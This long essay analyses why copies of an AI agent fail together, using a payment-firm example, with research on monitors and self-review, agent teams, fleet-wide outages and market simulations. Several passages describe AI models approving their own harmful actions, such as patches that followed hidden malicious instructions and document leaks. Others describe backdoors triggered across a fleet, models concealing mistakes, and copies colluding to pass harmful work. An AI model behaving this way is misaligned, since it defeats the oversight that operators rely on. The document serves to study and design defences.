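The best argument for using a copy as a monitor is that checking an answer may be easier than producing one. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks. They measured how much more likely an answer was to be right if a checking model had accepted it. For example, if 70% of a model's answers are right, and 85% of the answers the checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

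Gains were larger for mathematics and logic puzzles than for questions that depend on knowledge. Filling in a Sudoku grid can take a long search, while checking a finished grid takes one pass. But a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it. The payment firm has both kinds of task. A second copy can easily add up a column of figures again, but if the first copy lacks the knowledge to recognise a forged letterhead, the second lacks it too.

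### Judging an action in the same conversation

The firm could skip the second copy and ask the worker, in the same conversation, whether the payment it has just approved was safe. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement on ten models, using actions that included software patches and emails that leaked confidential documents. The models rated the same action both in a new conversation, where it appeared as something a user had submitted, and in the same reply or the one after it, where it appeared as the model's own output.

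Models tended to rate the same action as safer and more correct when it appeared as their own. In one test, they were five times as likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions hidden in the code. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

The bias was stronger for bad work, which made the ratings less informative. Given one patch that passed its tests and one that failed, GPT-5 rated the passing patch higher about 99% of the time in a new conversation, but only 89% of the time when it rated each patch in the reply that produced it. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same format and still rated the passing patch higher 99% of the time. A developer who tests a self-monitoring agent on another model's work could therefore miss the problem.

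Telling a model that it had written a patch barely changed its rating, so the bias seems to come mainly from where the action appears in the conversation. This favours using a separate copy as the reviewer. The copy has the same weights as the worker, but it sees the action in its own conversation as somebody else's, so it avoids most of the bias.

A new conversation doesn't guarantee a good review, however. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested how well models found 150 errors planted in 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts. The score combined the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A review in a new session scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, close enough to the new session's score that the difference could easily be due to chance.

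### Mistakes that survive a fresh start

Starting a new conversation also can't remove a blind spot in the weights. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes close to measuring a conditional miss rate directly. Six small models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged its own answers in a new conversation. On average, they accepted 71% of their wrong answers.

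The researchers also had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, without revealing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's mistakes were, they found that the odds of a judge accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the judge had written it. At those ratios, a judge that accepts half of the other models' mistakes would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

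When the models answered the questions again without seeing their earlier answers, they repeated the same mistake, or made a compatible one, in 79% of the cases they had got wrong. This suggests that they misread the image in the same way each time, and that favouritism was not the main cause. The 71% figure is probably too pessimistic for the payment firm, because the models were much smaller than those a firm would use for important work, and medical images proved harder to check than everyday ones.

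Jin and colleagues found that a more specific question helped. They asked about one visible detail that would distinguish the answer from an alternative, rather than whether the answer was correct, and used the reply to decide whether to accept it. This overturned 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers, but also 12.1% of the rightly accepted ones. The payment firm could similarly have the reviewer read out the account number on the invoice, then use ordinary software to compare it with the supplier register.

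Larger models have trouble with general questions too. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked coding agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, whether finished software was correct, without telling them who had written it. The agents were right 53% of the time. That figure covers reviews in general, so it can't show whether copies are worse than other reviewers.

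One reason may be that reviewers rarely test anything. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), reviewing agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but found the bug in only 56.2%. Just 8% of their steps ran code, and they often accepted the author's description as evidence that the code worked. A payment reviewer that reads the worker's explanation first could make the same mistake, so the firm might withhold the explanation until the reviewer has examined the invoice.

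A real test can be useful even if it reports very little. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents sequences of 20 programming requests, each building on the last. Agents working alone completed 51% of the sequences. They completed 59% when they could try one repair after a failed request, knowing only that it had failed an outside test.

### Favouritism or better work

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to choose its own output over another model's. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) linked it to a model's ability to recognise its own text, which raised the worry that AI judges are biased towards themselves. But a model may be right to choose its own answers. If it solves 90% of problems and its rival solves 60%, even a perfect judge will usually prefer its answers.

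*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers to test whether models favour their own answers because those answers are better or because of bias. Strong models favoured themselves mostly when they were right. But when they were wrong, stronger models tended to choose their own answer more often than weaker ones did. A monitor has to catch those errors, so a model's high overall accuracy as a judge is weak evidence that it will catch a copy's mistakes.

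A model may prefer its own wrong answer to a better one without favouring its own work, because a model that got a question wrong probably finds any answer to it hard to judge. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout favoured its own wrong answer 35.3% of the time. It favoured other models' wrong answers only 6.5 percentage points less often, and that difference is its preference for its own. Across 16 models and nine datasets, the judge's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

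This seems to conflict with the strong effect that Jin and colleagues found. One possible explanation is that two models often misread the same image differently. A judge that misreads the image would then be more likely to accept its own wrong answer, which fits its misreading, than the other model's.

The payment firm could reduce favouritism by hiding the worker's identity from the reviewer, but this wouldn't help a reviewer that can't recognise a genuine letterhead.

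### Judges that resemble the models they judge

Hiring a different model as reviewer might not be enough if the two models think alike. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of similarity called CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

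Observed agreement is the average probability that two models would choose the same option, right or wrong, on a multiple-choice question. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from unrelated models of the same accuracy.

Suppose two models are each right on 70% of questions with four options. If they were unrelated, both would be right on 49% of questions and both would choose the same wrong option on 0.3 × 0.3 / 3, or 3%, so they would agree on 52% by chance. If they agree on 76%, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5. A value of 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 is the maximum. Without this adjustment, any two strong models would look similar because both are usually right.

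Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. After the researchers allowed for each model's real accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as right, and 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version, the Llama model was more accurate, at 51% against the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

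A judge without an answer key has only its own beliefs to go on, so it will accept the mistakes it would have made, even if it doesn't reward resemblance itself. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they showed a correlation, not a cause. In a separate comparison of 130 models, they found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, which fits Kim and colleagues' finding about shared wrong answers.

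Lu and colleagues also found that models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model of another family check them. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. But bias isn't the only possible reason for a small gain from self-checking. Two of the stronger model families already rechecked their work while solving a problem, in 96% and 73% of their outputs, so fewer errors remained for a further check to catch.

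### When the different model is a weaker judge

The usual objection to these findings is that an unrelated reviewer may be worse at the job. Suppose a copy misses 60% of the worker's mistakes. A different model that misses mistakes independently of the worker would be better if it missed 50% of them, but if it missed 70%, the firm should keep the copy, however similar it is to the worker. Goel and colleagues' data give this objection some support, since the scores given by more capable judges depended more on whether the answers were correct.

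*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the choice directly. Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 problems. A reviewer then read each program, without running it, and returned either the original or a corrected version.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failed programs repaired | Working programs broken | Pass rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
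| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% → 84.5% |
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% → 89.7% |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% → 91.4% |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% → 82.8% |

A copy of Codex repaired nearly two-thirds of the failures in Codex's programs, so review by a copy can be worthwhile, although some of the gain may come from having a second try. Claude repaired more of these failures. In Claude's programs, both reviewers left seven of the ten failures unrepaired, and Codex did harm by rewriting programs that already worked.

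Ten failures are too few to show that the two reviewers were equally good at finding Claude's mistakes. The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the reviewer is allowed to do. A false alarm takes some staff time if the payment firm's reviewer can only send an invoice to a person, but it can turn a correct payment into a wrong one if the reviewer can change the payment. A firm that wants a different but somewhat weaker reviewer should therefore let it object to work but not change it.

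### A panel of reviewers

The firm might instead add more reviewers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority label as the right answer.

The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The formula for the effective number makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. More elaborate ways of combining the votes hardly helped, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

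Unanimous answers were also less reliable than they looked. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs and were wrong on roughly 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges.

People often disagreed about these sentences, so some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable readings. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent judges. The panel was worth 1.99 in another test, where judges chose between two replies and the right choice was known. Kohli attributes only about 7% of the shortfall to shared difficulty, but that estimate measures difficulty by how much people disagreed. Sentences that people find easy could be hard for every model, so the true share may be larger.

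The judges in this panel were different models. Nine copies of one model would probably be less useful, since errors across repeated runs of the same model often have correlations between 0.5 and 0.8.

Letting any one reviewer block a payment would catch more mistakes but raise more false alarms, as with a unanimous vote among copies. The average judge was wrong on about 32% of the pairs. All nine judges were wrong on only 5.1%, but at least one was wrong on 71%.

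### When each agent leaves the check to another

Agents working together can also miss a problem that any one of them would have caught alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, made up of a manager and eight programmers running on the same model. In one task, they had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to prioritize either safety or cost.

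Teams running Anthropic's Mythos Preview wrote programs that caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and small for two less capable models. But the gap did not always grow with ability. On a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

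Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice that it was missing patients, or try to repair it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap, but only 16% on the recommender, which was not statistically significant. The researchers observed the behaviours rather than assigning them, so the 84% does not prove that they caused the gap.

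Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap with a single agent, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. On the sepsis task, naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 points, slightly more than the single agent's 24-point advantage. On the recommender, a safety lead alone added only 1.5 points. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification was the most reliable arrangement, adding 32 points on the sepsis task and closing about two-thirds of the gap on the recommender.

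The single agent had the same weights as the teams and did better, so shared weights can't explain these gaps. The teams differed from it in how the work was divided. Teams built from several vendors' models might have the same problem if each agent looked after only its own part, though Srinivasan and colleagues tested only teams running one Claude model.

At the payment firm, shared weights raise the conditional miss rate, and diffusion of responsibility can raise the worker's failure rate too. If the worker checks less carefully because its prompt mentions a reviewer, and approves 10% of bad invoices instead of 5%, losses double even if the reviewer catches the same share of them as before. The firm can test for this by running the worker on the same invoices with and without the reviewer mentioned in its prompt.

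Copies whose training had given them a common goal at odds with the firm's might also approve one another's harmful actions deliberately.

Naming a safety lead helps only with checks that the agents neglect. If the supplier register would have exposed a forged bank account but neither agent looked, making one of them responsible for looking could prevent the loss. It would not help if their shared weights left both agents unable to recognise the forgery.

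## When a shared flaw could become a catastrophe

If a reviewer misses the same forgery as the worker it checks, the payment firm loses the value of one invoice. The loss could be enormous if all 10,000 copies received such forgeries on the same morning. Copies that fail together may have no more failures over the years than copies that fail separately, but their failures are concentrated on far fewer days.

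### The average day and the worst day

Suppose each of the 10,000 copies has a 0.001 probability of failing on a given day. On average, ten copies will fail per day, however strongly their failures are correlated.

| | Independent failures | β = 0.1 | Fully shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Failures on a typical day | about 10 | about 9 | 0 |
| Chance that at least one copy fails today | 99.995% | 99.99% | 0.1% |
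| How often all 10,000 fail | never, in practice | once in 27 years | once in 2.7 years |

With β = 0.1, a shared cause makes all the copies fail together about once in 10,000 days, or 27 years. On all other days, the firm's log looks like that of a fleet whose copies fail independently and slightly less often.

Testing is unlikely to reveal the problem. A year-long trial has only a 3.6% chance of including a day on which every copy fails, and the firm would have to run it for 82 years to raise that chance to 95%. If the trigger is an event that affects the whole fleet, such as a power cut, adding copies to the trial doesn't help, because 10,000 copies running for a day have only one chance of meeting it. The firm would learn more by inventing such events and simulating them.

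If each failure costs $10,000, all three fleets lose an average of $100,000 a day. The firm can budget for that if the failures are independent. But a day on which every copy fails costs $100 million, which would ruin a firm with $20 million in reserve. Staff who can handle 50 failures a day would need 200 days to handle 10,000.

Real shared causes often affect only part of a group, as most did in the nuclear data. If each shared cause hit a random tenth of the fleet, the same β would mean that 1,000 agents fail together about every 2.7 years. The firm would probably experience one of these smaller disasters before it came to depend entirely on the fleet.

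Correlation can also make a fleet safer. Suppose one copy's failure were enough to cause a disaster, such as publishing the firm's master password. The disaster would happen almost every day if copies failed independently, but only once every 2.7 years if all their failures had the same cause. Shared failure is more dangerous than independent failure when harm grows faster than the number of failures, as it does when reserves, staff or spare capacity run out.

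The same reasoning applies across firms. If 100 firms each have a fleet with β = 0.1 and their own template, one of them will lose its whole fleet about every 100 days, while the others can carry on. If they all use the same template, a loss like this may happen only once in 27 years, but it would leave all 100 firms without working agents at the same time.

### The argument and its premises

The argument that a shared flaw could cause a catastrophe has five premises:

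1. Many copies have real authority to spend money, control machines or change records.
2. They share a fault.
3. One trigger reaches them at about the same time.
4. They do the harm before people can intervene.
5. Whatever would take over their work has the same fault.

Agents that pay suppliers already give the first premise some support. A firm can limit the agents' permissions and spending, but the limits have to cover the whole fleet. A cap of $5,000 a day on each copy still lets 10,000 copies spend $50 million a day. A cap of $1 million on the fleet, enforced by ordinary software that the agents can't change, would hold even if every copy failed. For payments, such a cap may be the strongest objection to the whole argument. The objection is weaker for permissions that are hard to measure in dollars, such as deleting records or driving through a junction.

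The second premise has the best evidence, since repeated runs of one model often fail on the same tasks. Firms can reduce the risk by rolling out changes gradually, and Reid and colleagues recommend staged testing that slowly increases exposure to possible harm. Suppose the payment firm gives an update to 100 copies for a week. If the update has a fault that each copy triggers once in 1,000 working days, the firm has a 50% chance of seeing the fault that week. But if the trigger is an event that reaches the whole fleet on one day in 10,000, the chance is 0.07%.

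The variety of the copies' work is a good objection to the third premise. Ten thousand copies with the same blind spot do no harm until they meet something that exploits it, and copies working on different invoices rarely read the same text. If forgeries arrive one at a time, the firm can learn from the first and restrict the fleet. Yet some triggers reach every copy, such as a market crash or a false entry in a shared register. A faulty update can deliver the fault and the trigger together, as the changes to Grok's prompt showed on a small scale. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) cites a larger case from 2024, not directly related to AI, in which a faulty update to cybersecurity software disabled about 8.5 million devices.

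Whether people can intervene in time depends on what the agents are doing. If each copy makes one payment a minute, the fleet makes 300,000 payments in the half hour it might take someone to notice a problem and find the right switch. Holding every payment to a new account for a day would give staff time to cancel most of them, though suppliers would wait longer for their money. Some actions can't be cancelled, and in Nagaraj and Lee's mathematical model, nothing can substitute for prevention when the harm is irreversible.

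The fifth premise was true of Ariane 5, whose standby unit had the same software as the active one. A payment firm could avoid that by having clerks or older software ready to take over. But this works only if the firm has kept enough clerks and they can still do the job at short notice.

The five premises are not independent, so giving each a 50% chance and concluding that all five hold only 3% of the time would again be a mistake. A firm that uses one template everywhere to save money may also give it wide authority and lay off the clerks, which would make the first, second and fifth premises true together.

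### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. More than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. At least three vehicles obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

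Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car occasionally requests a confirmation check, according to the company's explanation quoted in Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Waymo said its vehicles successfully handled 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power failure. It later told city officials that a surge in requests for remote assistance had slowed its responses.

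A test of one car at one dark signal would probably have found nothing wrong, because the trouble arose when many cars sent requests to remote operators at once. Waymo declined to tell the officials how many remote operators it had, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose 1,500 cars share 50 operators, and each operator takes two minutes to answer a request. Together the operators can answer 1,500 requests an hour. If each car normally sends one request every five hours, about 300 arrive per hour and waits are short. If a power cut makes each moving car send one every half hour, the queue grows until about half the fleet is stopped, waiting for answers.

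The incident supports several of the premises. The software controlled heavy machines on public roads, every car followed the same rule, and the power cut triggered that rule across a large part of the city. The fifth premise was not strictly true, because the operators did not share the cars' flaw. But they were the backup for every car, and there were too few of them to help so many cars that day. A firm whose agents refer doubtful invoices to people could have the same problem.

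Waymo suspended its service that evening. It told Mission Local (2025) that it wanted to make sure emergency crews had clear access, and said the fleet was back on the roads by Sunday afternoon. Three days after the power cut, it announced a software update for the whole fleet, which is an easy repair when every car runs the same software.

The stall was a serious nuisance and could have cost lives, but it was not a catastrophe. A stationary car usually does less damage than one that malfunctions while moving, and the power cut affected only one city. Human drivers also kept most other vehicles moving. If the ambulances and fire engines had run the same software, they would have stalled too, leaving the city without that backup.

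### A market full of similar advisers

Financial markets are a more plausible setting for large losses, because when one group of investors sells, prices fall for all the others. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a market in which AI agents manage savings for many clients. Each agent assesses 20 large US companies, chooses how much of each to hold, checks the risk and trades. Kohli drew the underlying returns from 33 years of real prices.

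The agents in this market resemble a very small number of independent investors. In the model, the effective number approaches a limit as the number of clients grows:

effective number = 1 / ((1 − h)(c + (1 − c)H))

Here h is the share of the variation in agents' views that comes from each client's own circumstances, and c is the share of the remaining variation that is common to all AI providers. H, a measure of market concentration, is the sum of the squares of the providers' market shares. Kohli used h = 0.4 and c = 0.48. In September 2026 one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use, which makes H about 0.66 and the effective number about 2.0. Dividing the clients evenly among a very large number of providers would raise the effective number only to about 3.5.

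Kohli found that such a market was not much safer with more providers. The main measure was how far the agents themselves pushed the market down over five days, at a level they exceeded only 1% of the time. When agents managed 5% of the market, this fall was about 1.4%. Spreading clients evenly over ten providers changed it by only 0.2% of its size, far less than the uncertainty in the estimate.

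Agents with similar opinions mostly move money from one company to another. They may all buy one company's shares and sell a rival's, which causes crowding in those shares but little selling of the overall market. Prices fall across the market when every agent cuts its total risk at once. In the simulation, this was caused by automatic rules, including one that sold when prices became more volatile and another that halved a client's exposure after a loss of more than 15%.

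These rules are part of an agent's settings, so agents with entirely different weights can share them. Kohli tried varying the rules' thresholds, spreading each trade over five days and limiting total trading when it became heavy. Together these changes reduced the measured fall by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients. An adviser that held the same views but reviewed clients once a month, on different days, also caused much smaller falls than the agents, which checked risk every day and traded at once.

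Concentration in one model mattered when only that model received false information. Kohli gave agents an unduly pessimistic view for five days and compared the result with an identical market without the error. When the error reached only the dominant provider, with 80% of the agents, the market fell by up to 1.05%. When it reached only one of ten equal providers, the market fell by 0.19%. When it reached every provider, the market fell by 1.2% to 1.3%, whether or not it was concentrated. Using several models therefore protects against a fault in one of them, but not against a false news report that reaches all of them.

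The simulation also shows a risk that is not visible in average figures. Adding agents that managed 15% of the market raised its annual volatility only from 19.5% to 19.7%. But when Kohli replayed the crash of early 2020 with agents managing 10%, the market fell about 8.6 percentage points further. The rule changes reduced the extra decline to 2.5 points, although that figure is very uncertain. In a replay of 2008, the agents made the market's low slightly shallower because they sold early and bought back before the bottom.

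Kohli's agents follow programmed rules. Language models could also act alike for reasons the simulation leaves out, such as searching the same sources. The simulation also has no investors who deliberately buy when the agents sell, or who sell first because they expect the agents to follow. It is good evidence that the number of providers can be the wrong thing to worry about, but weaker evidence of how large a real crash would be. It also qualifies Nagaraj and Lee's warning about shared models, because the most dangerous thing the agents shared in the simulated market was a selling rule.

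### What an insurer fears

Insurers have a particular interest in correlated failures because they depend on their customers not all claiming at once. In November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a report on the subject. The university's *AI Resilience* (2026) summarises the report's main warning, that seemingly independent AI systems can share weaknesses, which could let failures spread across entire industries.

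The report distinguishes concentration from correlation. Concentration means that many organisations depend on one provider, model or piece of infrastructure, so a single breakdown affects them all. Correlation means that separate systems make similar mistakes because they have similar data, designs or ways of deciding, even when no provider has broken down. Cueto explains that correlation may become visible only when unrelated companies face the same pattern of complaints, claims or lawsuits. By then much of the harm may be done, which bears on the fourth premise.

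Researchers interviewed 50 experts for the report, 36 of them Zurich executives. The researchers sorted risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how far the losses could spread. Existing insurance can in principle cover limited, well-understood losses. At the other extreme, hardly anyone can determine the causes and scale of losses in advance. The largest of these losses may need joint public and private schemes, like those for natural disasters and terrorism.

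This is informed opinion, mostly from one insurer, and Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study did not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. The study therefore adds little evidence for the premises, but its practical advice is sound. Zurich recommends that companies trace their dependencies beyond their direct suppliers, and test whether they can override AI decisions or keep critical work going without AI. Such a test would show a company whether the fifth premise is true of it.

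The report also suggests watching for warning signs in insurance itself, such as higher premiums, lower coverage limits and new exclusions. By that measure, insurers were not yet alarmed. Cueto cites an August Reuters report that several insurers were mostly clarifying how existing cyber policies apply to AI rather than adding exclusions.

### Flaws of disposition

The payment agent approves forgeries because it can't recognise them. A model could also have a tendency to act against its operators' wishes even when it is able to do the job properly. For instance, it might have learned in training to conceal its mistakes, or it might have a backdoor and behave normally until a certain phrase or situation appears. Such a tendency would be in the weights, so every copy would have it, including any replacement or reviewer that runs on the same weights.

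A backdoor could also make copies fail together even when they do varied work, because whoever planted it knows the trigger and could send it to the whole fleet, perhaps as a line in an ordinary email. Developers may find backdoors hard to keep out, since poisoned training data might have little effect alone but create a backdoor when combined with other data. A developer who tested only the poisoned data could then wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

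Nobody seems to have measured how uniformly thousands of copies would act on a shared disposition while doing different jobs. Uniformity hardly matters for harms that one copy can cause alone, because a tendency that appears in one copy in a thousand would still appear in about ten copies in a fleet of 10,000.

Other harms need many copies to act together. Suppose a market collapses only if at least 9,000 of the 10,000 copies sell on the same day, and each copy sells with an average probability of 50%. If every copy decides independently, about 5,000 will sell and the market won't collapse. But if nearly all the copies sell in half of all situations and none sell in the rest, the average is still about 50% and the market collapses half the time. As with ordinary mistakes, a developer would need to know how θ varies from one situation to another as well as its average.

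Copies that can see one another's choices may also become more uniform. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues with ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. Each agent in a group started with one of two meaningless options. The researchers then showed one agent at a time what the others had chosen and asked it to choose again. Most models tended to join the majority, so a small lead could grow until the whole group agreed.

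The largest group that could reach agreement was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed in groups of 1,000, the largest size the researchers tried. De Marzo warns that individually well-aligned agents could settle into a harmful collective state through conformity alone.

That could make a common-cause failure worse, though it is not one itself. If a shared disposition led 60% of copies to sell, and each could see what the others were doing, the remaining 40% might follow. However, the models in the experiment are old, and the choice had no right answer and no consequences. Agents with a good reason to refuse might well resist the majority.

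Shared weights make a bad tendency easier to measure. A developer who suspects one can run the same template thousands of times in simulated jobs, vary the instructions and the work, and count how often the model acts on it in each situation. The results would apply to the whole fleet if the model behaves in the simulation as it does in real work. With a fleet of 20 different models, the developer would have to run the experiment 20 times.

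## Which differences make agents fail separately, and what they cost

Running 20 different models instead of one would multiply the firm's testing, so the firm needs to know which shared failures the variety would prevent. Each difference between two agents protects only against the causes of failure that it stops them from sharing.

### From random sampling to a phone call

The table lists the differences a firm can introduce, roughly from the shallowest to the deepest.

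| What differs | Shared cause it removes | What the agents still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | An unlucky draw in one run | The whole template and the input |
| Wording or layout of the input | A weakness that one form of the input triggers | Weights, prompt and the facts in the input |
| System prompt | A badly worded instruction | Weights, tools and data |
| Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) | A weakness that the extra training corrects in one agent | Most of what the base model learned |
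| Base model | Flaws peculiar to one model | Flaws common to all models, and the evidence |
| Evidence and tools | A false record or a faulty program | Weights and prompt |
| A check that is not a language model | Blind spots of language models | Mistakes in the firm's policy, and any data the check reads |

A deeper change, such as a new model, can prevent fewer joint failures than a shallower one. Suppose 100 bad invoices have fooled two copies of an agent, and investigators trace 40 of these failures to the supplier register, 35 to the weights, 15 to the prompt and 10 to the layout of the invoice. Using a different model for one agent, with the same prompt and register, can prevent at most 35 of them. A second source for account numbers could prevent 40 without a new model. The firm should therefore find out why its agents fail together before it pays to make them different.

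For generated programs, mixing models raised the share of the ideal gain from 0.27 to 0.44, while changing the prompt helped much less. Fine-tuning probably helps more than changing the prompt but less than mixing models. Kim and colleagues found that models with a shared base architecture chose the same wrong answers more often, so two fine-tuned versions of one model are likely to stay fairly similar. If the firm fine-tunes both on the same past invoices, they will also learn from the same mislabelled ones.

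Different models can also follow the same mistaken policy. In a German experiment on reactor protection that Bishop reviews, 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification. Acceptance testing removed most of the programmers' own mistakes, but 18 faults remained, and ten of those came from the specification. Likewise, if a firm tests its agents against its written payment policy, mistakes in the policy will probably survive.

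A check that is not a language model can help most if it errs in the opposite direction from the agents. Bishop describes pairs of faulty programs that never failed together because one program's fault always produced a 1 and the other's always produced a 0. The payment firm can do something similar with a fixed rule that refers every invoice whose bank account differs from the one it last paid. The rule will delay payments to many honest suppliers, but a more convincing forgery won't get a new account past it. It won't catch an inflated bill from a real supplier.

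A spending cap limits the loss whatever the cause, because it doesn't depend on judging the invoice. A person can make checks that none of the agents may be able to make, such as phoning the supplier on a number from an old contract. But a clerk who reads only the agent's summary of an invoice has little chance of noticing what the agent misread.

### Running the same agent on a changed input

The second row of the table has a precedent in ordinary software. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) includes a study by Knight and Paul Ammann of a method they called data diversity. The method is based on the observation that a program often fails only on special cases. If the inputs that make it fail occupy a small region, a slightly different input may fall outside that region, and the same program will then work.

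The method depends on re-expression, which means changing the input while keeping acceptable answers acceptable. A retry block runs the program once and, if a test rejects the output, runs it again on a re-expressed input. N-copy programming runs several copies of the program at once on different versions of the input, then selects an output by vote.

Ammann and Knight tried retry blocks on seven faults from the launch programs that Knight and Leveson had collected. They assumed that radar readings are slightly imprecise, so they moved each radar point to a random place on a small circle around its original position. The coordinates ran from −40 to 40, and the largest circle had a radius of 0.1. The table shows how much of each fault's failure probability remained.

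| Fault | One retry, radius 0.01 | One retry, radius 0.1 | Three retries, radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of the seven faults | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fault 7.1 | 59% | 26% | 3% |
| Fault 9.1 | 90% | 39% | 7% |
| Fault 6.2 | 98% | 87% | 75% |

The method eliminated four faults and barely helped with another. The size of the failure region explains much of the difference. Ammann and Knight needed grid points 0.2 apart to map one such region and a millionth apart to map another.

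Repeated retries help less than one might expect from the first. If Q is the chance that a re-expressed input fails again, the probability that the original run and all n retries fail is

P(all fail) = p × E[Qⁿ]

Three retries left 75% of the failures from fault 6.2. They would have left 66% if Q were 0.87 for every input that triggers the fault, but some inputs lie so deep inside the failure region that a small change rarely moves them out of it.

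These results also assume a perfect test for wrong outputs, which the payment firm doesn't have. Without one, the firm would have to give its copies different versions of an invoice and refer any disagreement to a person. Knight suggests that arrangement but doesn't report results for it.

Rewording a prompt is a fair analogue of re-expression if the right answer stays the same and the failure depends on the form of the input. The firm could scan an invoice at a higher resolution, list its items in reverse order, or give one copy of the agent the image and another a transcript. Any of these might help an agent that had confused two columns, but not one that can't recognise a forged letterhead, because the letterhead is forged in every version. Rewording can also do harm, because a model that paraphrases an invoice may leave out the unusual detail that would have exposed the fraud.

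The results of Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rewording an input will sometimes correct an agent's mistake, while Ding's suggest that many mistakes will remain. Neither study tested rewording as a safeguard. The firm could test this by rewording each bad invoice its agent has approved, running the agent again, and counting how often it still approves. Repeating the test with invoices the agent handled correctly would show whether rewording causes new mistakes.

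### Choosing models by how they write

Vendor names poorly predict which models will fail separately. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, published in September 2026, tests a way to compare models from their outputs alone. The researchers collected repeated answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how well each pair's answers compressed together.

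A file compressor saves space by exploiting patterns, so two texts with similar patterns take up less space together than apart. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined, the distance between them is

distance = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately. If they compress to 700 bytes together, the distance is (700 − 400)/500, or 0.6. If they compress to 560 bytes together, it is 0.32.

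Two answers can also seem close because they have similar lengths or use the same characters. The researchers therefore shuffled the bytes of every answer, which keeps its length and characters but destroys the order, and measured the distances again. They kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled distances did not predict.

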